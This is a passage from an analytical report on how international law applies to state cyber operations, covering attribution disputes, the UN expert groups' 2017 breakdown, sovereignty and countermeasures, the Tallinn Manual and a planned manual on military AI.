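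China also complains that attributions are politically motivated and lack proof, and it has sometimes responded with its own account. In 2024 its national virus response centre published reports that blamed a ransomware gang for Volt Typhoon's activity and accused American agencies of inventing the link to Beijing.

These objections have some basis in the agreed texts. The UN experts wrote in 2015 that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but they did not say how much evidence is needed or who should see it. Peskov's claim is wrong about the technical evidence in the Polish case, since CERT Polska published samples of the malware online. His claim is closer to the truth about the link between the hackers and the FSB. CERT-FR (2026) published a technical report alongside the French accusation, but it covers Turla, a set of hacking tools and methods used for espionage since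 at least 2004, so it does not supply the evidence for that link in the Polish case.

Careless statements make denial easier. Britain said the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people, but CERT Polska's similar figure is for customers who get heat from the large plant. CyberScoop reported that half a million people had lost their heat, which did not happen.

The choice of whom to accuse, and when, is political. A government may keep quiet to protect a source, a trade negotiation or an ally, so those publicly accused are a poor sample of those responsible. The accusations that governments do publish can still be true.

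### Why there is no independent investigator

An independent body that examines the evidence could address these complaints. In 2017 Microsoft called for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The same year, the American research organisation RAND proposed a consortium of companies and academics that would exclude governments.

Governments adopted neither idea. Lewis's analysis for RUSI dismisses outside verification in a single sentence without explaining why, but the EU's experience suggests some reasons. If EU members are reluctant to share intelligence with one another, they are unlikely to give it to an investigator who also answers to Russia and China. Without that intelligence, an investigative body would have had much the same evidence as CERT Polska and ESET, which disagreed with each other. An investigation might also require access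 to the accused government's networks. Capable states could no longer decide for themselves when to accuse others, and they would risk being named themselves. Russia and China demand proof, but they have resisted giving companies a role in the UN talks, so a body that depended on company researchers would probably not satisfy them.

The UN process has no complaint procedure, partly because it was set up to agree on expectations. It also works by consensus, so an accused state could veto any finding against it, and states disagree about the rules a tribunal would have to apply. Dominioni and Persi Paoli list state responsibility, the law on when a state is accountable for an act, among the subjects still in dispute after five years of talks.

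Lewis thinks the main problem with the norms is a lack of accountability, and he wants states to make more use of the Security Council, the only UN body whose decisions every member must carry out. But Russia, China and the United States can each veto such a decision. Estonia, Britain and the United States raised a Russian cyber attack on Georgia in a closed Council meeting in March 2020, and the Council took no action. The proposal is more promising for attacks by states that have neither a veto nor a protector with one, but other states were behind most of the best-known breaches, and for those the Council can offer only publicity.

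His comparison with the Missile Technology Control Regime is more useful, because its members checked compliance themselves, using shared intelligence and their own satellites and sensors. European governments similarly pooled what they knew to make the July accusation. But the missile regime's members mainly limit their own exports, while the governments that spoke in July were judging an adversary and promised nothing about their own operations. Missile tests are also harder to hide than cyber operations. A cyber version of the regime could probably begin only among states that do not attack one another, even though those states need it least.

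### What it takes to object

Enforcement therefore depends on other governments, which can react only to breaches they know about. The attack on Poland was visible because it damaged equipment and Poland chose to publish the details. If malware sits unused in a water company's network, nobody outside the company can object until someone finds it and discloses it.

States responding to a breach also need to name a culprit with enough confidence to withstand a denial. In the Polish case, two competent teams with access to the malware pointed to different hacking groups. Both groups work for the same government, so the disagreement did no harm. If one team had blamed Russia and the other Iran, the case might well have gone no further.

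Finally, a state must be willing to accept the consequences of objecting. Lewis notes that before 1990, tanks crossing the border between East and West would have met a prompt and forceful response, and that only a handful of cyber incidents have produced anything similar. The Europeans who spoke in July risked little, because their relations with Moscow could hardly get worse. A country that depends on the state it accuses has more to lose. RUSI counts Singapore among the governments newly willing to attribute operations to Chinese actors. Singapore did so in July 2025 despite its delicate position in the region, though it named only the hacking group and not China.

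## International law applies, but states dispute how

States have agreed in UN talks since 2013 that international law applies to what they do in cyberspace, but they have agreed on very little about what it requires. The governments that blamed Russia for the attack on Poland's heating plants were similarly vague about which law Russia had broken.

### What each document added

In a June 2013 United Nations report, experts from fifteen states, including the United States, Russia and China, wrote that international law, "and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable" in cyberspace. Until then, a government could have argued that the Charter, a treaty from 1945, did not cover computer networks. The experts also agreed that sovereignty applies to what states do with these technologies. They wrote that states "must" not use proxies to commit unlawful acts, but only that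 states "should seek" to keep others from using their territory for unlawful purposes. They left the question of how the law should work in practice for "further study".

The next group of experts devoted a chapter of its report to international law (United Nations, 2015). The twenty experts listed the main principles: sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. They referred only indirectly to the two hardest subjects, self-defence and international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises an "inherent right" of self-defence, but the experts noted an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law", without using the word "self-defence". According to Just Security,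 Western governments had wanted to name the right and others had refused. As a compromise, the experts recalled that the Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes Article 51. Similarly, they listed four principles of IHL without naming that body of law.

In 2021, the sixth group became the first to name international humanitarian law (IHL). Its experts noted that IHL applies only in armed conflict and that states need to study how and when its principles apply to cyber operations. They added that recalling the principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Russia and China were members of the group and accepted the passage. Cuba, which had argued the opposite four years earlier, was not a member.

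The 2025 report of the second working group, which represented all UN members, went little further. It reaffirms that international law applies. Its section on law quotes the UN Charter's articles on peaceful settlement and the ban on force, but not Article 51, on self-defence. It repeats the 2021 passage on international humanitarian law (IHL) as something the group "noted", then lists IHL among the subjects on which states had expressed views "without prejudice to their positions". Andrea Gronke and Dominique Steinbrecher, in their chapter on law in Dominioni and Persi Paoli's volume, find that the main addition was a detailed list of ways to train more people in international law.

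### The 2017 breakdown

The fifth UN Group of Governmental Experts held its last session on 19–23 June 2017, according to UN records. Its draft report would have named the right of self-defence, international humanitarian law, and a right to respond to another state's unlawful acts. Just Security calls the last of these a veiled reference to countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that international law lets a state take in response to another state's unlawful act. A typical cyber example is hacking back to stop an illegal attack.

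Cuba opposed applying self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law (IHL) to cyberspace. It argued that the draft treated the malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack. Its expert said that applying IHL would "legitimize a scenario of war and military actions" in cyberspace. Cuba also complained that self-defence and countermeasures allow a state to act alone, when it should take its dispute to a multilateral body. Russia and China reportedly rejected the text as well. The Cuban, Russian and American foreign ministries all published statements explaining their experts' positions, according to the European Society of International Law article *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*.

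Michele Markoff, the State Department official who served as the US expert, replied on the final day in *Explanation of Position* (2017). She rejected the idea that discussing these bodies of law was incompatible with a message of peace. She argued that a report covering peaceful settlement but not lawful responses would neither deter attackers nor make clear to other states that the law limits how a victim may respond. She concluded that the objectors believed their states were free to act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints on their actions".

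The United States had the better legal argument. The International Court of Justice found in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. IHL binds both sides regardless of who started the war. It protects a hospital's computers even in an illegal war, so applying it to a cyber operation does not make the war lawful. Just Security also points out that Cuba, Russia and China are all parties to a 1977 treaty that requires them to review new weapons for compliance with this law.

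Cuba's objection makes more sense as politics than as law. A state can use a right to respond only if it can identify its attacker and has the means to respond, and Cuba is much less able than the United States to do either. A UN report that named self-defence would also have given stronger governments a text to cite when they retaliated. Just Security accepts that this imbalance may have driven Cuba's position, but says it has no bearing on whether the right exists. It also suggests that some objectors wanted to deny Western governments a legal justification for responding to the objectors' own operations.

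Markoff's accusation went too far, however. Russia and China had accepted the ban on force and the rule against intervention in 2015, and nobody proposed withdrawing either rule. The objectors opposed a statement of what victims may do in self-defence or as countermeasures, which is different from claiming that attackers may do anything.

That October, the group's chair, Karsten Geier, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee (*First Committee 19th meeting*, 2017) that the experts had largely agreed on threats, norms, confidence-building and capacity-building. They had suggested procedures for notifying another state of an attack and templates for requesting information about serious incidents. They remained deeply divided both on how international law applies and on what to recommend for future work. Geier tried to rescue the report after the last session, and the "overwhelming majority"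 of experts, but not all, accepted his terms.

Because of the failure, states lost practical guidance as well as a paragraph on law. They did not get similar guidance until 2021, after they had split the talks in two.

### Sovereignty and the use of force

States have since defined their disagreements more precisely. Most positions in this table come from statements to the second working group, as Gronke and Steinbrecher record them. Britain's attorney general set out the country's view of sovereignty in a 2018 speech, and Estonia and France took their positions on collective countermeasures in 2019.

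| Question | One position | A competing position |
|---|---|---|
| Can a state breach sovereignty as such? | Yes, it is a binding rule: Austria, Brazil, France, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Thailand, Viet Nam | No, it is a principle behind other rules: United Kingdom |
| Should the UN say when a cyber operation is a use of force? | Yes: Brazil, Finland, Netherlands, United Kingdom | No, views differ too much: Israel, Russia |
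| Must a state act against attacks launched from its territory? | Yes, by law: Czechia, Denmark, France, Japan, Thailand | Treat it as a voluntary norm: United Kingdom |
| May a state take countermeasures on behalf of another? | Yes: Estonia | No: France |

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a ministry's server and deletes its archive, but nobody is hurt and the ministry keeps working. If sovereignty is a binding rule, the foreign state has probably broken the law, and the victim can demand reparation or take countermeasures.

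Britain holds that a victim must show that the attacker broke a more specific rule. The most likely one is the ban on intervention, which prohibits a state from coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Singapore and Estonia gave interference in elections as an example. Deleting an archive may not coerce anyone, so Britain might have to regard the operation as hostile but lawful. This interpretation gives Britain more room for its own operations in foreign networks, but fewer legal grounds to object when other states do the same.

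Far more states have endorsed sovereignty as a rule, but they disagree about what it prohibits. The African Union holds that any unauthorised access by a state to systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however small the effect. Germany says that negligible effects do not violate the rule. The African Union's position would outlaw most spying by hacking, which few major powers are likely to accept. Even a unanimous statement that sovereignty is a rule would therefore leave the most common type of intrusion in dispute. In 2024 Israel urged the working group not to try to resolve the question in its reports.

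The dispute over force is partly about where to set the threshold. Under the usual proposal, a "scale and effects" test, a cyber operation counts as force if its consequences are comparable to those of a conventional attack. This works well for physical damage, since an explosion at a chemical plant should be treated the same whether malware or a bomb caused it. The test is harder to apply to an operation that closes a country's banks for a month, because economic pressure has traditionally not counted as force. The Netherlands has said it cannot rule out treating an operation with very serious financial effects as force. Other governments would be reluctant to go that far, partly because sanctions can also do great economic harm.

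Self-defence has a higher threshold, because most lawyers take "armed attack" in Article 51 to mean only the gravest uses of force. The United States, however, claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. In the working group, Austria and South Africa affirmed that a cyber operation can trigger the right. Singapore, New Zealand and Thailand extended it to imminent attacks. Cuba, Russia and Syria urged extreme caution, fearing that cyberspace would become a theatre of war.

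Two governments can therefore agree that the UN Charter applies and still disagree on whether one may bomb the other in response to a cyber attack. This disagreement is the most dangerous, although it has mattered little in practice so far.

### Due diligence and countermeasures

Due diligence is the legal version of the norm on territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. France, Japan and several others apply this duty to cyberspace. Britain told the working group that due diligence belonged with the voluntary norms.

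Whether due diligence is binding matters most for attacks by criminals. A victim may be unable to prove that a government controls a ransomware gang but able to prove that the government knew about the gang and did nothing. If due diligence is binding, that inaction is unlawful and can justify a countermeasure. If it is only a norm, the victim can complain but has no legal claim on this basis.

A binding duty would also fall on states that host much of the world's computing and on states with few people to police their networks. Attackers routinely rent servers in countries that have no quarrel with the victim. Thailand and Egypt therefore said that a state's legal obligations should depend on its capabilities. This limit is sensible, but it makes breaches harder to prove, because a government can blame its inaction on a lack of skills. States could not agree on what the duty requires or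 whether it is binding, so the 2025 report mentions due diligence only as a topic.

A state that takes countermeasures also has to be right about the facts. If Poland had wanted to disable the servers behind the attack on its heating plants as a countermeasure, it would have needed to show that Russia had broken the law first, and it would have had to act to make Russia comply, not to punish it. If Poland had blamed the wrong state, it would have broken the law itself, however reasonable the mistake. Just Security notes that the rule for self-defence is less strict on this point, since a state only has to act as a reasonable state would in the circumstances.

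Israel, the Philippines, Switzerland, Malawi and Senegal asked for more work on countermeasures. China replied that this might be premature while states still disagreed about attribution. They disagree partly about whether an accuser has to publish its evidence. Australia, Denmark and France maintained that the law does not require it.

States disagree about whether they may take collective countermeasures, which are countermeasures that one state takes to help another. In 2017 Just Security treated it as settled that they may not. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said states that are not directly injured may take countermeasures to support the injured state. France rejected this position the same year, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to support it.

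Estonia has an interest in allowing collective countermeasures, in which allies respond on behalf of the injured state. A small country may have excellent defences but little ability to disrupt an attacker's networks, while its allies may be able to do so easily. Without their help, it often cannot answer an unlawful operation as a large state could. Opponents argue that collective countermeasures could draw more states into a dispute in which the original accusation may be wrong. Russia and its allies could use the same rule. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of the law, left open the general question of whether such countermeasures are lawful in 2001, and the 2025 report does not mention countermeasures of any kind.

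### Who has published a position

When the second working group began in December 2021, 23 states had published a national position on how international law applies to cyber operations. Fifteen of those positions appeared in an official UN collection that year. Another 12 states published theirs during the group's work, including Canada, Costa Rica, Cuba, Pakistan, Poland and Thailand. Belgium and Slovenia did so after it ended.

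By mid-2026, 37 states had published national positions, in addition to the common positions that the African Union and the EU each issued in 2024. The EU told the working group that more than a hundred UN members had published their views individually or collectively. The figure is right, since the two regional texts cover 81 UN members and 21 of the 37 national positions come from states outside both organisations, for a total of 102.

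Fifteen of the 37 national positions come from EU members and only one, Kenya's, from a member of the African Union. India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Mexico each spoke on international law at least twenty times in the working group, but none has a position among the 37. Several smaller states, including Fiji, Malawi, Mauritius and Vanuatu, have said they are writing theirs.

States that share a common position can still disagree on specifics, as France and Estonia, both EU members, do about collective countermeasures. The African Union's common position may have changed the debate more than the EU's, because it gave dozens of governments with no position of their own a detailed one to cite. It also showed that a strict reading of sovereignty has support well beyond Russia and China.

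Governments that have published positions on international law in cyberspace generally agree that the UN Charter applies, and that they must settle disputes peacefully and may not intervene in one another's internal affairs. Most states in the working group also accepted that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to cyber operations during armed conflict. In 2023 five countries, including Colombia and Estonia, submitted a paper on areas where views were converging. By July 2025 it had 21 sponsors from five continents and the Pacific, including Egypt, Germany and Viet Nam. The paper supported stronger language on IHL, human rights law and state responsibility, but almost none of that language reached the final report.

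Russia, China, Cuba and Nicaragua expressed reservations about international humanitarian law, repeating the argument that applying it would militarise cyberspace. Iran and Cuba even doubted whether the UN Charter applies automatically as a whole, although the expert groups had accepted in 2015 that it does. More states now explain their views of the law, and in more detail, but the consensus rule keeps most of these views out of the agreed texts.

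The documents are still useful because a government that has called a type of operation unlawful will find it harder to defend conducting one. They can also contribute to customary law, which develops from what states do and what they accept as law, and they would contribute more if governments also applied them to real cases. Expert restatements such as the Tallinn Manual take positions on many of the open questions but do not bind states.

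### Why "how" is harder to agree than "whether"

A government can affirm that international law applies without giving up any operation it considers lawful, and hardly any government considers its own operations unlawful. Agreement on how the rules on sovereignty or the use of force apply would constrain governments more, because it would determine whether particular operations are lawful.

Ambiguity therefore preserves freedom of action, which states want for different purposes. Britain's reading of sovereignty leaves room for operations below the level of coercion. Russia's resistance to naming self-defence makes it harder for others to justify a forceful response. In 2017 Markoff asked for "clear and direct statements" only on the bodies of law governing how a victim may respond and how states must fight. The American statement did not ask the group to decide which peacetime operations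 breach sovereignty, and a clear answer to that could have restricted the United States.

The dispute over a treaty gives governments another reason to hold back from settling how existing law applies. Canada, Ireland and Mexico told the working group that the law has no gaps, but that states' understanding of it does. Russia, Iran and Cuba, which want a treaty, said the law itself has gaps. Settling how existing law applies would weaken the case for a treaty, so governments that want one have little incentive to help. Those that oppose one have an incentive to describe the law as clearer than it is. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand accepted that existing law applies but were willing to study gaps and perhaps negotiate new rules later.

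Some of the uncertainty is genuine. States keep most of their operations secret, so there is little public practice from which to infer a rule. Many foreign ministries also have few lawyers who know the subject. China cited this shortage in arguing against inviting legal experts to brief the working group, saying that more technical discussions would burden developing countries. Many other governments, including those of developing countries, wanted to hear from experts.

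The most promising method was to discuss how the law applies to fictional cases. UNIDIR ran a workshop on such cases in November 2023 with support from China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and others. Delegates can say what the law requires in a fictional dispute without accusing anyone or admitting to anything. Germany and Australia liked the method because they expected it to build common understandings, while Russia and Iran liked it because they thought it would reveal the need for a treaty. Despite this support, the 2025 report does not mention scenario exercises, as Ghana and the Netherlands pointed out.

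### The same sentence for military AI

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirms in its first operative paragraph that international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout all stages of the life cycle of military AI. The life cycle runs from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning.

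On paper, the General Assembly's resolution on military AI goes further on international humanitarian law (IHL) than the cyber texts. The cyber negotiators took eight years after agreeing that the UN Charter applies to mention IHL explicitly, and the second working group could only repeat that mention. One reason for the difference is that the Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so Russia could not keep IHL out of the text. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report that a follow-up resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

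In the 2024 sentence, international law applies at each stage only "to matters governed by it", which is nearly circular. Naming every stage therefore does not create duties at stages where states have none. International law regulates wartime attacks in great detail but offers much less guidance on how a company should choose training data for a targeting system. The clearest obligation before use is the duty to review new weapons, which binds the parties to the 1977 treaty.

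Governments already disagree over whether IHL itself requires human control over autonomous weapons. Members of the autonomous-weapons GGE agree that IHL applies and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2025 most of them supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but according to Bruun and colleagues, they disagreed on its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law already implies such control. The United States regarded control and judgment as useful guidance for complying with the law, but not as legal requirements.

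Austria and the United States would apply different legal tests to a drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks any it finds, with nobody watching. On the Austrian view, sending it out could be unlawful because no human exercises enough control, even if it hits only tanks. On the American view, legality depends on whether the attack distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles and keeps civilian harm within legal limits. Human control may be a good way to meet those requirements, but an attack that met them without it would not break the law.

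States also dispute when human control is required. India and Israel questioned whether the phrase would require it during design, deployment and use alike. The qualifier in the 2024 resolution does not specify which duties apply at which stage. States also disagree about how much control is enough. A group of mostly Latin American states, with Nigeria, the Philippines and others, proposed a draft protocol in 2023 built around "meaningful human control". Eleven European governments argued in 2025 that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The word "context-appropriate" brings these positions closer together, as "inherent right" did for self-defence in 2015, but the compromise could break down in the same way once somebody asks for detail.

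The dispute over whether existing law has gaps has also arisen in the talks on autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, but did not say whether it should be binding. Others replied that existing law is sufficient and that the group should clarify how it applies. The camps differ from those in cyber. Russia wants a binding cyber treaty, but both it and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution that called for work towards an instrument on autonomous weapons. Governments seem to judge whether the law has gaps partly by whether new rules would restrict their rivals more than themselves.

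Less is clear about military AI outside autonomous weapons. The 2024 resolution asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect states' views on this wider field, and he reported in June 2025. Only 31 member states had sent submissions, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. States listed topics for further discussion, including compliance with IHL, common definitions, and AI systems that directly support combat operations. Guterres's main concerns included uncertainty about how international law applies to AI.

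The answers for autonomous weapons may not carry over to software that recommends targets. A human officer still approves each strike, so a rule requiring a human decision is easy to satisfy. The harder legal question is how much the officer must check before relying on a recommendation, especially when the software produces targets faster than anyone can examine them. States that submitted views mentioned the shrinking time for targeting decisions as a risk, but this does not settle how much time or evidence the law requires.

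## The Tallinn Manual and expert interpretation of the law

While governments argued over how international law applies to cyber operations, a group of lawyers wrote their own answers in the *Tallinn Manual*, a set of numbered rules with a commentary on each. The manual is not binding, but it addresses questions that diplomats had left out of the UN texts, such as whether deleting a database in wartime counts as an attack.

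In 2009, two years after the attacks on Estonia, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, commissioned the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). Michael Schmitt, an American professor of the law of war, directed the project. The *Tallinn Manual* explains that NATO accredits the centre but neither funds it nor includes it in its command structure. The eleven countries that sponsored the centre at the time were all NATO members.

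### How the experts wrote a rule

The organisers invited practising lawyers with cyber experience, academics specialising in the law on the use of force and armed conflict, and technical experts who could check that the text made practical sense. All served in a personal capacity. The San Remo Manual, a similar earlier work on naval warfare, was a more open project, with 57 participants and 95 associated experts and observers, according to Dahl.

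For the first edition, a rule went through these steps:

1. An expert researched a topic and proposed a rule with an outline of the commentary.
2. One of three teams revised the draft.
3. The whole group debated it in Tallinn and sometimes sent it back to the team. The group met eight times between 2010 and 2012, for three days each time.
4. An editorial committee checked the commentary, and outside specialists reviewed it.
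5. The group approved the final text in July 2012. Any expert could block a rule.

NATO's Allied Command Transformation, US Cyber Command and the International Committee of the Red Cross sent observers, who joined the discussions and drafting but could not block anything.

Some of the experts wanted stricter or looser rules than the ones the group adopted. The group kept the wording broad where there was little law to draw on. The commentary records the experts' disagreements, including majority and minority views, even splits and positions that only a few of them held, without naming who held them. In the second edition, the experts also tried to include states' views that none of them shared.

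The UN's expert groups also worked by consensus, but they could publish only what every member accepted. The Tallinn experts could agree on a general rule and then publish four interpretations of it. Publishing the differing interpretations made agreement easier and gave government lawyers a list of the arguments an opponent might use.

### Two editions and an unfinished third

| | 2013 edition | 2017 edition |
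|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use of force and armed conflict | The same, plus the law that applies in peacetime |
| Rules | 95 | 154 |
| Listed experts | 20 | 19 |
| Consultation with states | None; states kept their distance | Three two-day meetings with over 50 states and international organisations |

The first edition left out crime and most espionage. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* called it a "magisterial work" of modest practical importance, because almost all conflict in cyberspace stays below the level of an armed attack. The second edition added subjects that government lawyers deal with more often, including sovereignty, state responsibility, human rights and diplomatic law.

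The Dutch foreign ministry organised the consultation, known as the Hague Process. Governments commented unofficially on the drafts, and their comments often led to changes, according to Schmitt in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017). The experts made the final decisions. Marten Zwanenburg, a legal adviser at the ministry, saw a further benefit in letting governments exchange views with one another, according to the Asser Institute's *The Tallinn Manual 2.0 and The Hague Process* (2016).

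The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) combines the work of two groups of experts, and neither approved the other's chapters. The first group updated its own rules on force and war, while a second, more international group wrote the peacetime rules. The more international group therefore had little say over the law of armed conflict, the part that matters most for military AI.

CCDCOE began work on a third edition in 2021 and expected it to take five years. It invited experts anywhere to suggest changes online, and planned to revise the rules in light of what states had said and done since 2017. *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), published by the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice in June, reported that two of the institute's lawyers had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Five years have now passed, and the 2017 edition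 is still current.

### Is a civilian database an "object"?

Suppose that during a war one side's military hackers delete the other side's pension records. No computer is damaged, but hundreds of thousands of people stop receiving their pensions. If soldiers had blown up a civilian archive holding the same records on paper, they would plainly have broken the law.

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, forbids attacks on "civilian objects" (Article 52) and defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" (Article 49). A lawyer therefore has to ask whether deleting the records is an attack and whether the records are an object.

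Most of the Tallinn experts answered no to the second question. They reasoned that data are intangible and so do not fit the ordinary meaning of "object". They also relied on the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. On this reading, deleting the pension records is not in itself an attack on a civilian object, but it could become one through its physical effects. Most of the experts considered a machine damaged if it needed replacement parts to work again, and a minority would have counted any operation that disabled the system as damage.

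A minority also argued that some data must count as objects, because otherwise an army could erase a country's social security, tax and bank records without having to consider whether the harm to civilians was excessive. They were thinking of the treaty's purpose of protecting civilians from the effects of war.

Critics of the majority add that the 1987 commentary distinguishes a thing from an aim, such as winning a battle, and was hardly written with databases in mind. This weakens the majority's best textual argument. But the minority view also has a problem. If every file is an object, altering a page on a civilian website might be an attack. Its supporters usually try to avoid this by protecting only essential data, a limit they have to read into the treaty. The minority view fits the purpose of the law better but is harder to apply than the majority view.

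Even under the majority's view, the law limits what data armies may delete. They must take constant care to spare civilians in any military operation, and separate rules protect the data that hospitals need to function.

States have since moved some way towards the minority view. France said in 2019 that the principle of distinction protects content data such as bank and medical records. Romania and Costa Rica later took similar positions, and Costa Rica stated outright that civilian data are civilian objects. Israel disagreed in 2020, saying that only tangible things can be objects under current law. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade publication's summary of a CCDCOE study, reports that NATO's members have not settled the question and that several want to consider it further.

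Ukraine recently took the position that an operation counts as an attack if it causes physical damage or a loss of function that requires new parts. It presented this as a middle way between the Tallinn majority's view and a broader reading. But most of the Tallinn experts already held that view, as the law professor Rain Liivoja explains in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Even a government that studies the manual closely can struggle to tell what the majority thought.

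Liivoja believes a treaty amendment would help but is unrealistic for now. A practical measure, the "digital emblem" that the Red Cross is developing, is further along. It marks medical networks as protected, as a red cross marks an ambulance, and CCDCOE tried it in an exercise in 2025. It would not help protect pension records, because it only signals protection that medical services already have.

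### Did governments use the manual?

The best-known study of the manual's influence is *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018), published in the American Journal of International Law by Dan Efrony, a former chief lawyer of the Israeli military, and Yuval Shany, a law professor. They examined eleven cyber operations that came after the manual's first edition, including the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. For each, they asked how the governments involved had reacted and whether they had applied the law as the manual describes it.

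States hit by cyberattacks condemned them and sometimes retaliated, but rarely named the legal rule that the attacker had broken. Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn Manual's rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They thought the need to coordinate responses to attacks might eventually make governments more interested in the rules.

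The study has limits. The peacetime rules appeared in February 2017, so the governments responding to the Sony and Democratic Party hacks could not have cited them. Silence is also hard to interpret, since a government may accept a rule and still have reasons not to mention it. A published reply, *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, raises the concern that Efrony and Shany treated the experts' opinions as rules by writing of the "Tallinn Rules" and measuring states against them.

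Later evidence is more favourable to the manual. In 2019 the Dutch government generally endorsed its rule on sovereignty, and Germany cited it repeatedly in its 2021 position. The NATO allies in the CCDCOE study define an attack in almost the same words as the Tallinn experts. France explicitly rejected the experts' definition because it depended on physical damage, but the manual still influenced France by giving it a starting point for its own argument. None of this shows that the manual changed what any state's hackers did.

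Most governments still haven't published a national position on how international law applies in cyberspace, as Khotcholava (2026) notes in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. One reason is that a published position can count as evidence of what a state accepts as law, so a careless sentence may be quoted back at it for decades. A government that calls a particular attack illegal also invites questions about its evidence and what it will do next, and it looks weak if it then does nothing. It can avoid most of these problems by calling the attack "reckless" instead.

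*Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that if states do not work out the rules themselves, projects like the manual may push the law in directions they dislike. It gives this as the reason the Dutch government sponsored the Hague Process, which allowed even governments that had ignored the first edition to object to a draft of the second.

### Whose law is it?

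Critics of the manual often begin with who wrote it. The experts behind the first edition came overwhelmingly from NATO countries and their close partners. They regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States for evidence of customary law, and members of the group had helped write each of the four. This was a narrow base, because customary law is supposed to reflect the practice of states generally.

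Schmitt replied that these four manuals are public, while many others are not, and that the group also drew heavily on the Red Cross's study of customary law. The organisers responded to criticism of the group's membership by recruiting experts from China, Belarus, Japan and Thailand for the second group and sending drafts to more than fifty reviewers around the world. This was an improvement, but it came too late for the rules on war, for the reason given above.

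The link to NATO is a weaker objection if it means that the alliance dictated the content. CCDCOE states on its *Tallinn Manual* page that the book represents only its authors' views, and Schmitt writes that the centre never tried to influence them. Britain, a leading NATO member, rejects the rule on sovereignty, so the alliance did not get everything it might have wanted. But US Cyber Command helped to draft the first edition as an observer and no Russian or Chinese equivalent did, which gave governments that already distrusted the West an easy reason to dismiss the manual.

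The most serious criticism is that the experts presented contested law as settled. They described their rules as existing law and left out their views on what it should become. In the first edition, Schmitt admitted that it would be "an exaggeration" to call every assertion in it an incontrovertible restatement of the law. He left this caveat out of the introduction to the second edition and called that edition an objective restatement, although peacetime law was if anything less settled. Defenders can point to the commentary, where the experts recorded their doubts at length. This is a good answer for lawyers who read the commentary, but it helps less when a minister's briefing quotes only the rule.

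Schmitt and his colleagues agreed that only states make international law. On that view, the manual is a well-organised set of proposals, and its rules gain authority as governments adopt them.

### The Oxford Process

A group of international lawyers based at Oxford University tried a lighter method in 2020. Hackers were attacking hospitals during the pandemic, and the lawyers wanted to state the relevant law quickly. They published a statement on health care, about two pages long, and invited colleagues to sign it, which more than a hundred did. Further statements followed on vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware, the last of them in 2021. Microsoft supported the project.

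Each statement covers one kind of target or operation and sets out what states must not do and what they must do to stop others. The statements do not settle whether sovereignty is a rule or exactly where the threshold of force lies. Those questions could stay open because attacking a hospital's computers, for example, is unlawful under several legal theories at once.

Issuing a statement is quicker than writing a manual and involves more people. It also avoids the appearance of a small group legislating for everyone. But a statement is less useful to a government lawyer because it contains no detailed commentary or account of who disagreed. Statements work best on conduct that nearly everybody already objects to. Since 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) has used an even less formal approach, running workshops where CCDCOE's members and partners discuss fictional scenarios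 so that governments themselves interpret the law.

### A manual for military AI

One project closely follows the Tallinn model. The Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, began drafting a manual on AI in January 2025. Schmitt directs it with Sean Watts, another Tallinn expert. According to the institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, the work should continue into 2027. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore (NUS CIL), a partner in the project, expects publication in 2028.

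The drafters began with autonomous weapons and have since added other military uses of AI, including software that supports decisions. They have held workshops on subjects from naval warfare to state responsibility, and one with AI companies. Watts told a workshop in Singapore that the drafters would consult states, and that the text would be reviewed by outside specialists, editors and a "red team" assigned to attack the drafts. NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026) also records that Watts wants to capture the range of reasonable legal views rather than promote one position.

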